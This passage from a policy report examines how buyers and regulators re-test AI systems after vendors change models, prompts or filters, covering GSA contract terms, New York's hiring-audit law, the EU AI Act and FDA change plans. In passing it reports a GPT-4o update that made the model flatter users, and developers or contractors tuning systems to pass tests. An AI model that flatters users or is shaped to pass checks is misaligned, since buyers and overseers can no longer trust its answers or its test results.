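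Neither chatbot could search the web during the inspection, but by the time the review came out in June 2026, VA had told the inspectors that Copilot Chat now could. Web search can correct outdated answers but also introduce unreliable sources, so anyone who had tested the chatbot's clinical summaries without it would have had reason to retest them. An error report without the date and settings couldn't show whether the problem began before or after the change.

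### Why buyers find re-testing hard

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025 to find out what makes monitoring difficult. Rao and colleagues combined notes from the workshops with a review of 87 papers. Attendance at the three workshops adds up to 216, although Rao and colleagues elsewhere give a total of over 250.

One problem they identify is drift, which broadly means that performance gets worse or the incoming data changes. Software can detect that residents have started asking shorter questions, but this doesn't show whether the chatbot's answers are still right. To check that, the city needs ground truth, a set of correct answers to compare with the chatbot's. Benefits officers marked the answers during the pilot, but paying them to do so every week would be expensive. In some fields, the right answer becomes known late or never. Workshop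 participants also asked whether anyone had recorded a baseline, and how far performance should fall before somebody has to act.

Fragmented logs make it harder to find the cause of a wrong answer. The city's website might record the question, while the contractor's server records the passages it retrieved and the vendor's system records which model answered. If nobody can join those records, the city may know that an answer was wrong but not whether the new model or the rebuilt index caused the error.

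Rao and colleagues also describe how little information developers and customers share with each other. A developer may not know how customers use its model unless they report back, and customers can't see much of what happens inside the model. This is partly because logs may contain personal data that the holder can't legally share, and because companies have little incentive to publicise their own incidents.

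One participant described the difficulty of keeping up with vendors' rapid releases and making sure that staff could monitor new features before using them, a problem close to that of re-testing after a change. Participants also asked how often to re-evaluate, and one of the reviewed papers includes the question of which criteria should trigger re-evaluation. NIST's own summary, *New Report*, also lists how often to monitor as an open question. Experts have therefore not agreed on a re-evaluation trigger that hospitals and cities without one could copy.

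These findings show which problems practitioners and researchers consider important, but not how many organisations have them. NIST didn't record the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. At the largest workshop, where participants could choose more than one role, about 84 of the 157 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms, so buyers were probably a minority.

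### Where the answers and the case reports disagree

Surveys depend on what respondents know and are willing to admit. One person, typically the chief information officer, usually answers for a whole hospital and may not know what every department does. Nobody checked the answers against test records. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to correct for differences in response rates by size, region, ownership and similar characteristics, but the weights can't correct for differences in interest in AI, and hospitals that do little monitoring may have been less likely to reply. The 79 per cent is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, even under the survey's loose definition.

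The case reports give a much worse impression. In the 2021 Michigan study, Epic's widely used sepsis model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. In 2024, 82 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI said they had checked at least a few models for accuracy. Practice may have improved since the Michigan study, since the share checking all or most of their models rose from 63 per cent in 2023 to 71 per cent in 2024. But the survey doesn't cover what the checks found or whether hospitals acted on them, so a hospital that kept a model it had found to be weak would give the same answer as one that switched it off.

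Timing can also explain some of the disagreement. A hospital that checked its breast-screening AI every January could truthfully report that it monitors the system. But if a scanner upgrade in February tripled the AI's recall rate, as in the British records, the next check would be eleven months away.

Case reports have the opposite bias, because a failure is more likely to attract a study or a news story than a check that worked. Michigan's hospital caught its excess sepsis alerts itself, and other hospitals may have caught similar problems without publishing anything. A future survey could give a more accurate picture by asking hospitals for the date each system's version last changed and the date they last tested it.

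## Procurement rules and contract terms

A hospital or city can record when its system last changed only if someone tells it. Vendors' standard terms promise little notice, but a buyer with enough bargaining power can insist on its own terms. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the whole federal government can order from, has written unusually detailed terms of this kind. Its AI clause, 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026. It gives federal agencies some right to try a replacement model before the old one disappears, to be told about harmful changes, and to run their own tests on the system their staff use. Some of these rights are much weaker when the contractor resells another company's model.

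### Three versions of the clause

GSA published the first draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The draft covered every contract for AI and made the contractor responsible for its suppliers' compliance. Contractors objected, and in June GSA invited comments on a narrower draft. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA received more than 75 comments and issued the final text at the end of September.

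GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulations for a category of contracts without formal rulemaking first. The clause will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a permanent rule. Officials may add it to existing contracts but don't have to.

| Term | March draft | June draft | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | All contracts for AI | Those where a language model processes government data | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
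| Access to the successor model | Reasonable efforts, 30 or 15 days | Same | Same |
| Notice of a harmful change | Within 7 days of identifying it | Same | Same |
| Tools for the government's own tests | Contractor must provide them | Contractor must provide them | Contractor must make best efforts |
| Suspending the system | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Same | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for removing the system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

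*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists chatbots, agents and document tools among the products the clause covers. The clause does not cover a contractor's purely internal use of AI.

American cities might benefit too. GSA's March draft defined "Government" by reference to a law that also lets state and local governments buy software from GSA's catalogue. If GSA kept that definition, a city that orders a chatbot from the catalogue could have the same rights as a federal agency. A city that buys one elsewhere would have to copy the terms into its own contract.

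### Trying the successor first

Before discontinuing or replacing a model, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the successor alongside the old one. The agency should get at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends this structure to private buyers but notes that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee.

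In month 2, the overlap would have let the invented city put the pilot's 1,000 questions to both models in the same week, with the same prompt and documents, and find the new errors before any resident did. But time would be tight. If a benefits officer needs three minutes to mark an answer, the successor's 1,000 answers take 50 hours. A 15-day window has ten or eleven working days, so one officer would have to spend about five hours a day marking. That would leave no time to rewrite the prompt and mark everything again.

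GSA's March draft does not define "major" or "minor". If updates are classified by version number, the move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol would count as minor and get 15 days, even though more answers got worse than improved on two of Xu and Wu's three tests, partly because the formatting changed.

Access to a successor model doesn't include a right to keep the old one if the new one fails. In a private contract, Zava would want a decision point before the old model is withdrawn, and enough test evidence by then to reject the replacement. The March draft let an agency and a contractor agree on different change terms for a single order, so a careful agency could have asked for a 60-day window or, if hurried, given it up altogether.

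### When another company retires the model

The 30-day window works best when the contractor decides when a model retires, but often the contractor doesn't. According to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), most contractors use or build on other companies' models and can't compel the developers to cooperate. The coalition wanted a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability when a developer refuses. The Business Software Alliance (2026) complained that contractors would have to make requirements "flow up" to developers over whom they have no leverage. Its members include OpenAI, so the complaint came partly from a model developer.

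GSA partly addressed these objections by adding an exception that the March draft lacked. When a third party controls the retirement, the contractor only has to report it within five business days of learning of it, and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

How much time this leaves depends on the third party. The table applies the rule to notice periods that vendors have given, assuming a contractor resold each model and used all five days.

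| Retirement | Provider's notice | Days left when the buyer hears |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic | 61 days | 54 |
| GPT-4.1 in GitHub Copilot | 25 days | 18 |
| DigitalOcean's normal policy | 14 days | 7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google | Changelog entry on the day | None |

In the last case, a different model could answer users for a week before the contractor had to mention it.

Contractors are right that a reseller can't keep another company's model running, but it can choose suppliers that give longer notice. A reseller doesn't need five working days to forward a provider's notice, so a buyer could reasonably ask to be told the same day. Zava also suggests asking to see the notice itself, along with the contractor's proposed dates for the switch.

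GSA also narrowed the clause to cover fewer companies further down the supply chain. In June, the terms applied to companies based on their role in developing or running the model. They now apply to subcontractors that handle government data, as the chipmaker Nvidia had urged. If a contractor runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer never sees the data, so it has no duty to report changes. The buyer loses little, because the weights can't change without the contractor's knowledge.

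Military orders may become an exception to GSA's terms. A defence law for 2026 lets the Pentagon impose only listed clauses on commercial subcontractors, and the Pentagon had not published the list as of July. The Business Software Alliance expects the law to stop military buyers from enforcing GSA's terms on model developers, even when they order through GSA.

### Notice of harmful changes

A contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that makes the system noticeably more biased, less accurate or truthful, or less protected by safeguards. The report must describe the change and its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and any harm the contractor found. Unlike vendors' retirement policies, this duty covers changes made under the same model name.

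The seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, which may be long after it happened. Under GSA's terms, OpenAI could have reported the update that made GPT-4o flatter users several days after restoring the old model. For Anthropic's month-long routing bug, the seven days would have started only when the company found it. Even a late notice would have some value, because an agency could check the work its staff did with the faulty version.

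The contractor's duty to report a change also depends on whether it judges the change harmful. If an upgrade fixes 60 of the city's old errors but introduces 40 new ones, accuracy rises and the contractor may have nothing to report.

Both drafts had a notice term that could have covered such an upgrade. GSA's March draft required at least 30 days' notice before any planned material change to the AI systems the contractor had disclosed. The June draft required 30 days' written notice before a contractor added or replaced a model, according to Alston Privacy. Neither Will nor Zava mentions this requirement when describing the final clause, so a buyer who wants advance notice of every model change should check the final wording and, if necessary, ask for the term separately.

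*Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), from a trade group, asks GSA to replace the broad "material change" wording with a standard based on risk. Vendors adjust their services constantly, and an agency notified of every adjustment might stop reading the notices. But changes to the model itself may be rare enough to report, since monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues suggests one or two a year per endpoint.

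### Testing the system that staff use

The government may run its own automated tests on the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for government users. A test of the model alone would leave out the product's prompt, filters and documents. GSA's June definition of a language model system listed nearly all the parts that changed in the city's chatbot, including system prompts, knowledge bases, retrieval and guardrails. The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to delete that list, arguing that it would extend the definition to ordinary search software and other products that aren't generative AI.

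The alliance also objected to the tests, arguing that many contractors had no automated testing tools to offer and that GSA had not made clear whether they would have to build them. It wanted advance notice, limits on how often the government could test, and widely accepted benchmarks instead of secret ones. GSA relaxed the requirement to supply testing tools but kept the right to use its own benchmarks.

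Keeping some tests secret is sensible, because a developer can train its model on public ones. OpenAI had trained its preview of o3 on most of ARC-AGI-1's public training set, for example. But a contractor can't easily fix or dispute a failure if it can't see the question. The June draft let the government keep its methods secret unless it took action against the contractor, which seems a fair compromise.

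Civil liberties groups worried that the wording was vague. The government may test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told FedScoop could mean very different things to different people (Will, *‘Hallelujah’*, 2026). Such a test could itself cause drift if a contractor rewrites the system prompt to pass it, because the agency's earlier accuracy results would no longer describe the system its staff use.

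Two less prominent terms also affect re-testing. The contractor must provide summaries of which model handled a request and which sources it retrieved, if the system records this information. These summaries would help an agency work out whether a wrong answer came from a new model or a rebuilt index.

The other term requires the contractor to delete the government's data, including embeddings and indexes, when the contract ends, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. A city with the same terms that wanted to keep its pilot's index for later comparisons would have to ask for it before the contractor deleted it.

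### Suspension and costs

If a test goes badly, the government can suspend use of the model at any time. This is less favorable to contractors than the June draft, which allowed suspension only until they fixed the problem. The right is more useful to a buyer with a second system ready. Without one, the city would have to choose between a chatbot that gives bad advice and no chatbot.

The March draft did not specify who pays when an agency tests a new model. It required the contractor to supply the testing tools, so the agency would presumably have paid its own staff to write questions and mark answers. At $60 an hour, the city's 50 hours of marking would cost $3,000 each time. A buyer that expects several model changes a year could ask the vendor to pay for retesting after any change the vendor chose to make.

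The only payment the drafts' performance terms explicitly require is for failure. Under the March draft, a contractor that lost its contract for violating the "unbiased AI principles" would have owed the reasonable cost of removing its system. Under the final cap, a contractor with a $2 million order would owe at most $500,000. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that contractors had also gained written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause.

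Contractors did not get everything they asked for. PSC, a contractors' association, wanted GSA to phase the clause in (PSC 2026), but it took effect only three weeks after the final text came out. Palantir had called on GSA to withdraw the rule.

### Memos and model terms from other public bodies

Two memos from OMB, the White House budget office, set requirements that agencies must put into their contracts with vendors. Under M-25-22, from April 2025, agencies should arrange for vendors to tell them before adding new AI features to a product already under contract. City employees told Johnson and colleagues about vendors adding such features without notice. The Business Software Alliance points out that the same memo encourages agencies to let vendors do their own testing where appropriate, which saves the agency money but means the testing is not independent.

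The second memo, M-26-04, requires contracts to address the administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". GSA wrote these principles into its drafts, then removed most of the wording after complaints that contractors couldn't implement it.

In Europe, public buyers can attach the EU's model contractual clauses for AI to an ordinary contract. The version updated in March 2025 has a full set of terms for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. The full set requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the contract, including after delivery. The clauses are voluntary and don't cover payment, so a buyer would need to settle who pays for re-testing in the main contract.

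American local governments can use templates from the GovAI Coalition, a network that San José started. The templates include a standard vendor agreement and a fact sheet on which the vendor describes its system and how well it performs. A completed fact sheet describes the system only at the time the vendor filled it out, so a city could require a new one, with the exact model identifier, whenever the model changes.

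The *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, published in February 2025, advises departments to monitor AI systems for drift and to involve procurement staff from the start. But it is guidance for officials and doesn't bind suppliers, so a department that wants 30 days with a successor model has to negotiate for them.

### The case for changing models quickly

Long notice and careful testing also delay deployment by more than the Pentagon considers acceptable. In January 2026, it set a goal of fielding new AI models within about 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for choosing vendors.

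One reasonable argument for this is that new models usually score higher on average than the ones they replace. If a chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month and a new model would raise its accuracy from 90 to 92 per cent, each month of delay means 200 more wrong answers. A slow buyer may even miss a model altogether. Google, for example, replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash eight weeks after releasing it.

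But every upgrade that Sheng and Lu tested also brought new errors. Errors may be harder to notice and correct in an intelligence summary than in a draft memo, so an average gain is a weaker reason to rush upgrades to systems that write those summaries.

The Pentagon's target and GSA's window are compatible. GSA's terms give the agency time with both models before the old one is withdrawn, and do not stop it from using the new one before then. An agency with access on release day could test for three weeks, give the new model to a few teams in the fourth week, and keep everyone else on the old one. This plan fails if the vendor provides access late or the prompt needs rewriting.

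### The order to stop using Anthropic's products

In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase the products out. A federal judge temporarily blocked the order in late March.

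GSA released the first draft of its AI clause soon after what Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". One term would have barred an AI system from refusing government requests because of the vendor's own discretionary policies, which would have ruled out limits like the ones Anthropic had insisted on.

The vendor usually withdraws a model, but here the customer's own government ordered the withdrawal. Contract terms about a vendor's successor model are little help in that situation. An agency would have to find another company's model, adapt its prompts and test the result, perhaps without being allowed to run the old system alongside the new one. Experiments on moving prompts between rival models have had mixed results, so agencies could not assume their old prompts would work.

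The GOV.UK Chat team changed vendors by choice and could run another pilot before opening the service to the public, but a federal office that had to stop using its vendor at once had no time for one. No agency appears to have published test results from before and after a switch, so it is unclear whether the replacements performed better or worse.

An agency can prepare for such an order as it would for a vendor's bankruptcy or sudden withdrawal, by keeping its questions, prompts and documents outside the vendor's service and regularly running its regression set on a second company's model. This costs money every year, though the agency will not need it in most years.

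### Evidence of enforcement

There is no public record yet of an agency using GSA's clause to suspend a model, penalise a late notice or recover costs. That is unsurprising so soon after the clause took effect. GSA did not plan to add it to its main catalogue of contracts until 6 November, and many existing contracts may still not include it.

Enforcement could also happen without outsiders knowing. Contractors must notify the contracting officer of a material violation within 72 hours, but this notice is private. In the March draft, GSA treated its tests as government data it did not have to disclose. An agency could find a fault, send the results to the contractor and get a repair without publishing anything.

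The order against Anthropic shows that the government can remove a vendor, but it is not evidence that the clause works, because it came from the president and predated the clause's first draft. There is also no sign that OpenAI was penalized for retiring GPT-4.1 with half its stated notice. Its public contracts did not guarantee that notice.

Zava suggests that buyers test their rights during the pilot, before any dispute, by running a benchmark on the production system and retrieving one of the promised records to see what is missing. A contractor that can't arrange this while it is still trying to win the contract is unlikely to manage it in the 15 days before a model retires.

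## Regulators' rules for systems that change after approval

Unlike a contract, which protects only the buyers who negotiate it, a law can cover every system of a certain kind. Lawmakers have to decide when an earlier test result is no longer valid. They have tried setting a date for the next test, requiring a new assessment after a large enough change, approving planned changes in advance, and making developers monitor their own systems. A yearly test can come many months after a change. The other approaches work sooner, but only if somebody notices the change, and the vendor may be the only company that knows when a hosted AI system has changed.

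### New York City's yearly bias audit

Local Law 144 covers software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote in New York City. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may rely on an independent bias audit for one year and then needs a new one. The employer is responsible for the audit even if a vendor built the tool.

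The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Its main figure, the impact ratio, is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women, the rates are 30 and 22.5 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.75. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, though, and doesn't require employers to act on a bad result.

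A fixed date is easy to check and doesn't depend on a vendor announcing its updates. But the audit normally uses records of the tool's past decisions, and these may come from several versions. Suppose a vendor replaces the model after nine months, and the women's impact ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.70. If the numbers of male and female applicants and the men's selection rate stay the same every month, the ratio for the whole year is

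$$\frac{9 \times 0.95 + 3 \times 0.70}{12} \approx 0.89$$

That is comfortably above 0.8, although the tool now in use is well below it. An auditor could avoid this mismatch by using only the last three months of data, but DCWP does not prescribe a period.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every published audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor in 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, or published a new audit that the researchers missed.

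A new audit may rely on old data. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's reports. The reports also lacked version numbers, so Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether a change in the results came from a change in the tool. About one report in six used test data instead of real decisions, and in at least one case the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. An audit based on random scores meets the deadline but provides no information about any version of the tool.

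Researchers at Cornell University found published audits at only 18 of 391 companies, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one that has no duty to publish, a problem the researchers named in the title of their study, *Null Compliance* (2024).

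The city was also slow to look for violations. New York State's Comptroller examined DCWP's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. Of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line, 75 per cent never reached DCWP. The agency has agreed to most of the recommended changes. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff and counts algorithmic decisions among its priorities.

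The weak results therefore come partly from poor enforcement, which a city can fix without changing the law. But better enforcement would not stop a vendor from replacing a tool the week after its audit. Facchini's repeated tests showed that a model's pattern of bias can change within a year even if its name stays the same.

### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a change to a system can trigger a new assessment. The Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider (roughly, the organisation that puts its name on it) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. For most of the uses the Act lists, the provider does the check itself.

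These duties have not started yet, so there is no record of how the rules on changes work in practice. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification is a change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan for and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a change, even if only the organisation already using the system will use the modified version. Recital 128 in the Act's preamble gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Changes to systems that continue to learn in use are exempt if the provider planned, assessed and documented them at the start.

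CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, applies the definition to a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. If the retailer adds performance reviews and video analysis and uses the system to choose staff for promotion, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts its results for different groups.
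- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, and accuracy changes significantly.

In the last case, much depends on whether the original assessment anticipated a new model. A provider can therefore reduce its later work by describing future changes broadly at the start. The Commission could limit this by requiring a test and a pass mark for each planned change. As of June 2026, it was still preparing its guidelines. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which CERRE's paper appeared, and all three would probably gain from a narrow definition.)

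CERRE also describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The risk system's maker recalibrates it under a predeclared plan. The update improves the estimates for elderly patients, but the alarm system now receives scores unlike those it was validated on and may perform worse. Neither system has clearly had a substantial modification. The British breast-screening software had a similar problem when a scanner upgrade tripled its recall rate.

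The definition is also hard to apply to systems built on hosted models, because the provider must judge changes that another company makes. The Act requires a written agreement under which suppliers give the provider of a high-risk system the information and help it needs. But Facchini finds no notice period in the Act for changes to the underlying model, so a provider may not learn of a change in time to assess it beforehand.

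Buyers can also take on a provider's duties. If a city bought a high-risk system and substantially modified it, the city would become the provider of the new version and have to carry out the assessment. City staff would therefore need to know what counts as a substantial modification before they reconfigured the system.

### Rules for the models underneath

The AI Act has separate duties for companies that supply general-purpose models. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set out when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

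Very few buyers will reach that level. To reach it with a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a company would have to train the full model on about 5 trillion more. A contractor that trained it on 50 million tokens of benefits guidance would use about 1/300,000 of the original computing power.

Companies can calculate the threshold before they start a change, but it measures the effort behind the change rather than its effect. Abraham and Bucknall point out that it mainly concerns further training and leaves out many changes to the system around the model. A new prompt or filter, for example, needs no training. The threshold also doesn't apply when a developer updates its own model. Under the guidelines, the developer's later training normally counts as part of the same model's life, and the developer must keep that model's documentation up to date.

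California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers' own updates. Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

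The law leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires each large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a modification is big enough to need a report. Developers can fit these criteria to their technology, and outsiders can check whether a developer followed its own criteria. But a developer can set a high threshold. A buyer gets a public report at best, because the law doesn't require the developer to keep the old version available or to test the new one on the buyer's task.

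### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

Under US law, the maker of a medical device must normally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Makers often know in advance which changes they will want, and since December 2022 the FDA has had explicit legal power to approve a plan for them, called a predetermined change control plan, along with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

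FDA guidance for AI devices, which the agency finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

1. A description of the modifications, specific enough for the maker to test each one.
2. A modification protocol, which explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks set in advance.
3. An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

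The maker of a breast-screening product could use such a plan for scanner upgrades. The description might allow a new recall threshold for each version of the scanner's software. Under the protocol, the maker might test the AI on 5,000 recent mammograms from the upgraded machines and release the new threshold only if the AI detected at least 90 per cent of known cancers and recalled no more than 8 per cent of women. The impact assessment would cover the risk that a threshold chosen to reduce recalls also misses cancers.

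This design's main strength is that the maker commits to a pass mark before it has a finished update to sell. The FDA also examines the test itself, whereas a provider under the AI Act usually assesses its own plan. The approach relies on foresight, because a plan that omitted scanner upgrades would not have helped the British hospitals.

Most AI devices on the American market have no such plan, partly because the FDA authorised many of them before the 2022 law. Public records can show that a device has a plan, but generally not how often the maker has used it, since changes within the plan need no new application. That makes it hard to judge whether devices with plans have performed better after updates than those without.

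The design works best for a model that the maker trains itself. A maker that builds on another company's language model could use a fixed snapshot of it and write a plan for moving to its successor. The plan would specify the test cases, the pass marks and what to do if the successor failed. But the FDA wants the plan to describe specific modifications, and the maker can't say much about a model that the vendor hasn't built yet. The agency might accept a replacement defined by its test results, but probably not a general promise to adopt the vendor's next model.

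Without a plan, the maker could lose the old model before the FDA clears the new one, even if it applies on the day it gets notice. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but the FDA's target for its most common type of device review is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant.

A plan can't cover changes that the maker doesn't know about, such as a new filter on the vendor's servers. The FDA's quality rules, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026, require the device maker to have, where applicable, a written agreement that a supplier will give notice before changing its product. The public terms of the large model vendors contain no such promise. A maker would have to negotiate one or run an open-weight model on its own machines.

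### Monitoring in the AI Act and vehicle software rules

The AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Where relevant, this post-market monitoring must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems, as in CERRE's hospital. The organisation using the system must also monitor it and tell the provider about risks. This monitoring can reveal the effects of unannounced changes.

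How much monitoring reveals depends on what the provider measures. The EU AI Act requires a monitoring plan in proportion to the system's risks, but it doesn't set a number of answers to check each month. Providers must alert the authorities only to serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights, and normally have 15 days to do so after learning of one. A chatbot that gave a few hundred people the wrong savings limit might never reach that level.

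Car regulators have dealt with remote software updates for longer. UN Regulation No. 156, adopted in 2020, has applied to all new vehicles sold in the EU since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its process of managing updates. Before each update, it must check whether the new software affects anything the authorities approved, such as steering or braking. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extended or new approval.

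The manufacturer must also record the software's configuration before and after an update and identify the vehicles that should receive it. If an update fails, the car must return to the earlier version or a safe state. The rules also provide for an identification number for the software covered by an approval, which an inspector can read from the car and check against the approval papers. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing comparable at the nine AI companies they studied.

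An AI version of this rule would be harder to apply to hosted systems. A car manufacturer normally decides when software reaches its vehicles, even if a supplier wrote the code. The city has no such control over its chatbot, because the vendor's new model begins answering residents as soon as the vendor points the alias to it.

### The benefits chatbot under each design

The table applies the four designs to the invented city's chatbot, although none of them would clearly apply in reality. For instance, Local Law 144 covers only employment tools, and a chatbot that explains benefits but doesn't decide who gets them is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. The table therefore assumes that each design covers the chatbot and concerns the accuracy of its answers. It also assumes that the city tested the chatbot at the end of the pilot and again in month 12, but did not read the vendor's changelog.

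| Change | Yearly test | New assessment after a substantial modification | Plan approved in advance | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 2: alias moves to a newer model | Caught ten months later | Missed, because the city doesn't know | Missed, for the same reason | Caught if staff mark a sample of answers |
| Month 5: prompt gets a warmer tone | Caught seven months later | Probably exempt as a minor edit | Caught if the plan covers prompt edits | Probably missed unless answers get much worse |
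| Month 7: index uses a new embedding model | Caught five months later | Depends on the effect on accuracy | Caught if the plan covers the index | Caught if staff mark a sample of answers |
| Month 9: vendor adds a filter | Caught three months later | Missed at first | Missed at first | Caught through the rise in refusals |
| Month 12: original model retires | No change in the answers | No change in the answers | No change in the answers | No change in the answers |

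The test includes every change marked "caught" in the second column, but the city can't necessarily tell which change lowered the score. The retirement in month 12 doesn't change the answers, because the chatbot switched to a newer model ten months earlier.

A plan approved in advance works best for the two changes that the city and its contractor make themselves, editing the prompt and rebuilding the index, because they know when these are coming and can test first. If the city used a snapshot instead of an alias, it would also control when the model changed and could include that in the plan, but the filter would still arrive without notice.

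Monitoring is the only design with a good chance of catching the vendor's changes within weeks, but that depends on the sample size. If benefits officers marked 50 answers a month, a fall in accuracy from 90 to 86 per cent would mean an average of two more errors a month, which is well within ordinary variation. Counting refusals takes almost no effort and would quickly reveal the new filter.

### Abraham and Bucknall's triggers

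Abraham and Bucknall argue that terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" are too vague for a company to know when to act. They propose three triggers for re-evaluation, with stricter duties for more serious changes.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
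| Drift | A measurable shift in the model's answers to a large set of prompts under the same name | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a prompt, filter, search system, router, tool, computing budget or tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

The component trigger would make the biggest difference to a buyer. It applies even if no one has shown that the answers got worse, so the vendor would have had to disclose the city's new filter in month 9. It would also have covered the prompt line that limited Claude Code's replies, which had passed Anthropic's first tests. The proposal is aimed at vendors, but a city could apply the same rule to its own web team.

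However, the list of components omits the model's weights. A vendor that retrained a model slightly and stayed below the capability and drift thresholds would arguably have nothing to disclose. Adding the weights and their numerical precision to the list would solve this.

Under the capability and drift triggers, a vendor also has to run benchmarks after every change to find out whether it must run the full evaluation. That is reasonable if the benchmarks are short and automatic, but it means testing even the changes that turn out not to need a full evaluation.

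### Facchini's case for re-audits after model changes

Facchini proposes repeating fairness audits after events that change the model, rather than at fixed intervals. The organisation using the model would treat a retirement notice, an announced redirect or a changed fingerprint (an identifier that some services return with each answer) as a reason to audit again. Vendors would have to announce such events and state in every response which model produced it.

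Facchini's rule would have worked well for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google redirected to its successor in October 2026. The redirect would have prompted a new audit at once, whereas under New York's yearly rule an audit from September would still have counted for another eleven months.

Event-based auditing would have worked less well for Claude Fable 5.1, whose results shifted within five weeks although none of the events Facchini lists had visibly occurred. Such audits therefore need regular measurement or a yearly test as a backup, at least until vendors disclose changes to their servers and filters.

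Facchini also suggests auditing a whole class of models, since some biases persist from one model to the next. Such an audit could support a general warning, for example that language models tend to favour founders with elite degrees. It can't replace testing an individual product, because the size of that preference varied widely between models, and a chatbot's errors about savings limits may disappear or multiply with the next version.

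### Arbitrary thresholds, tuning to the test, and cost

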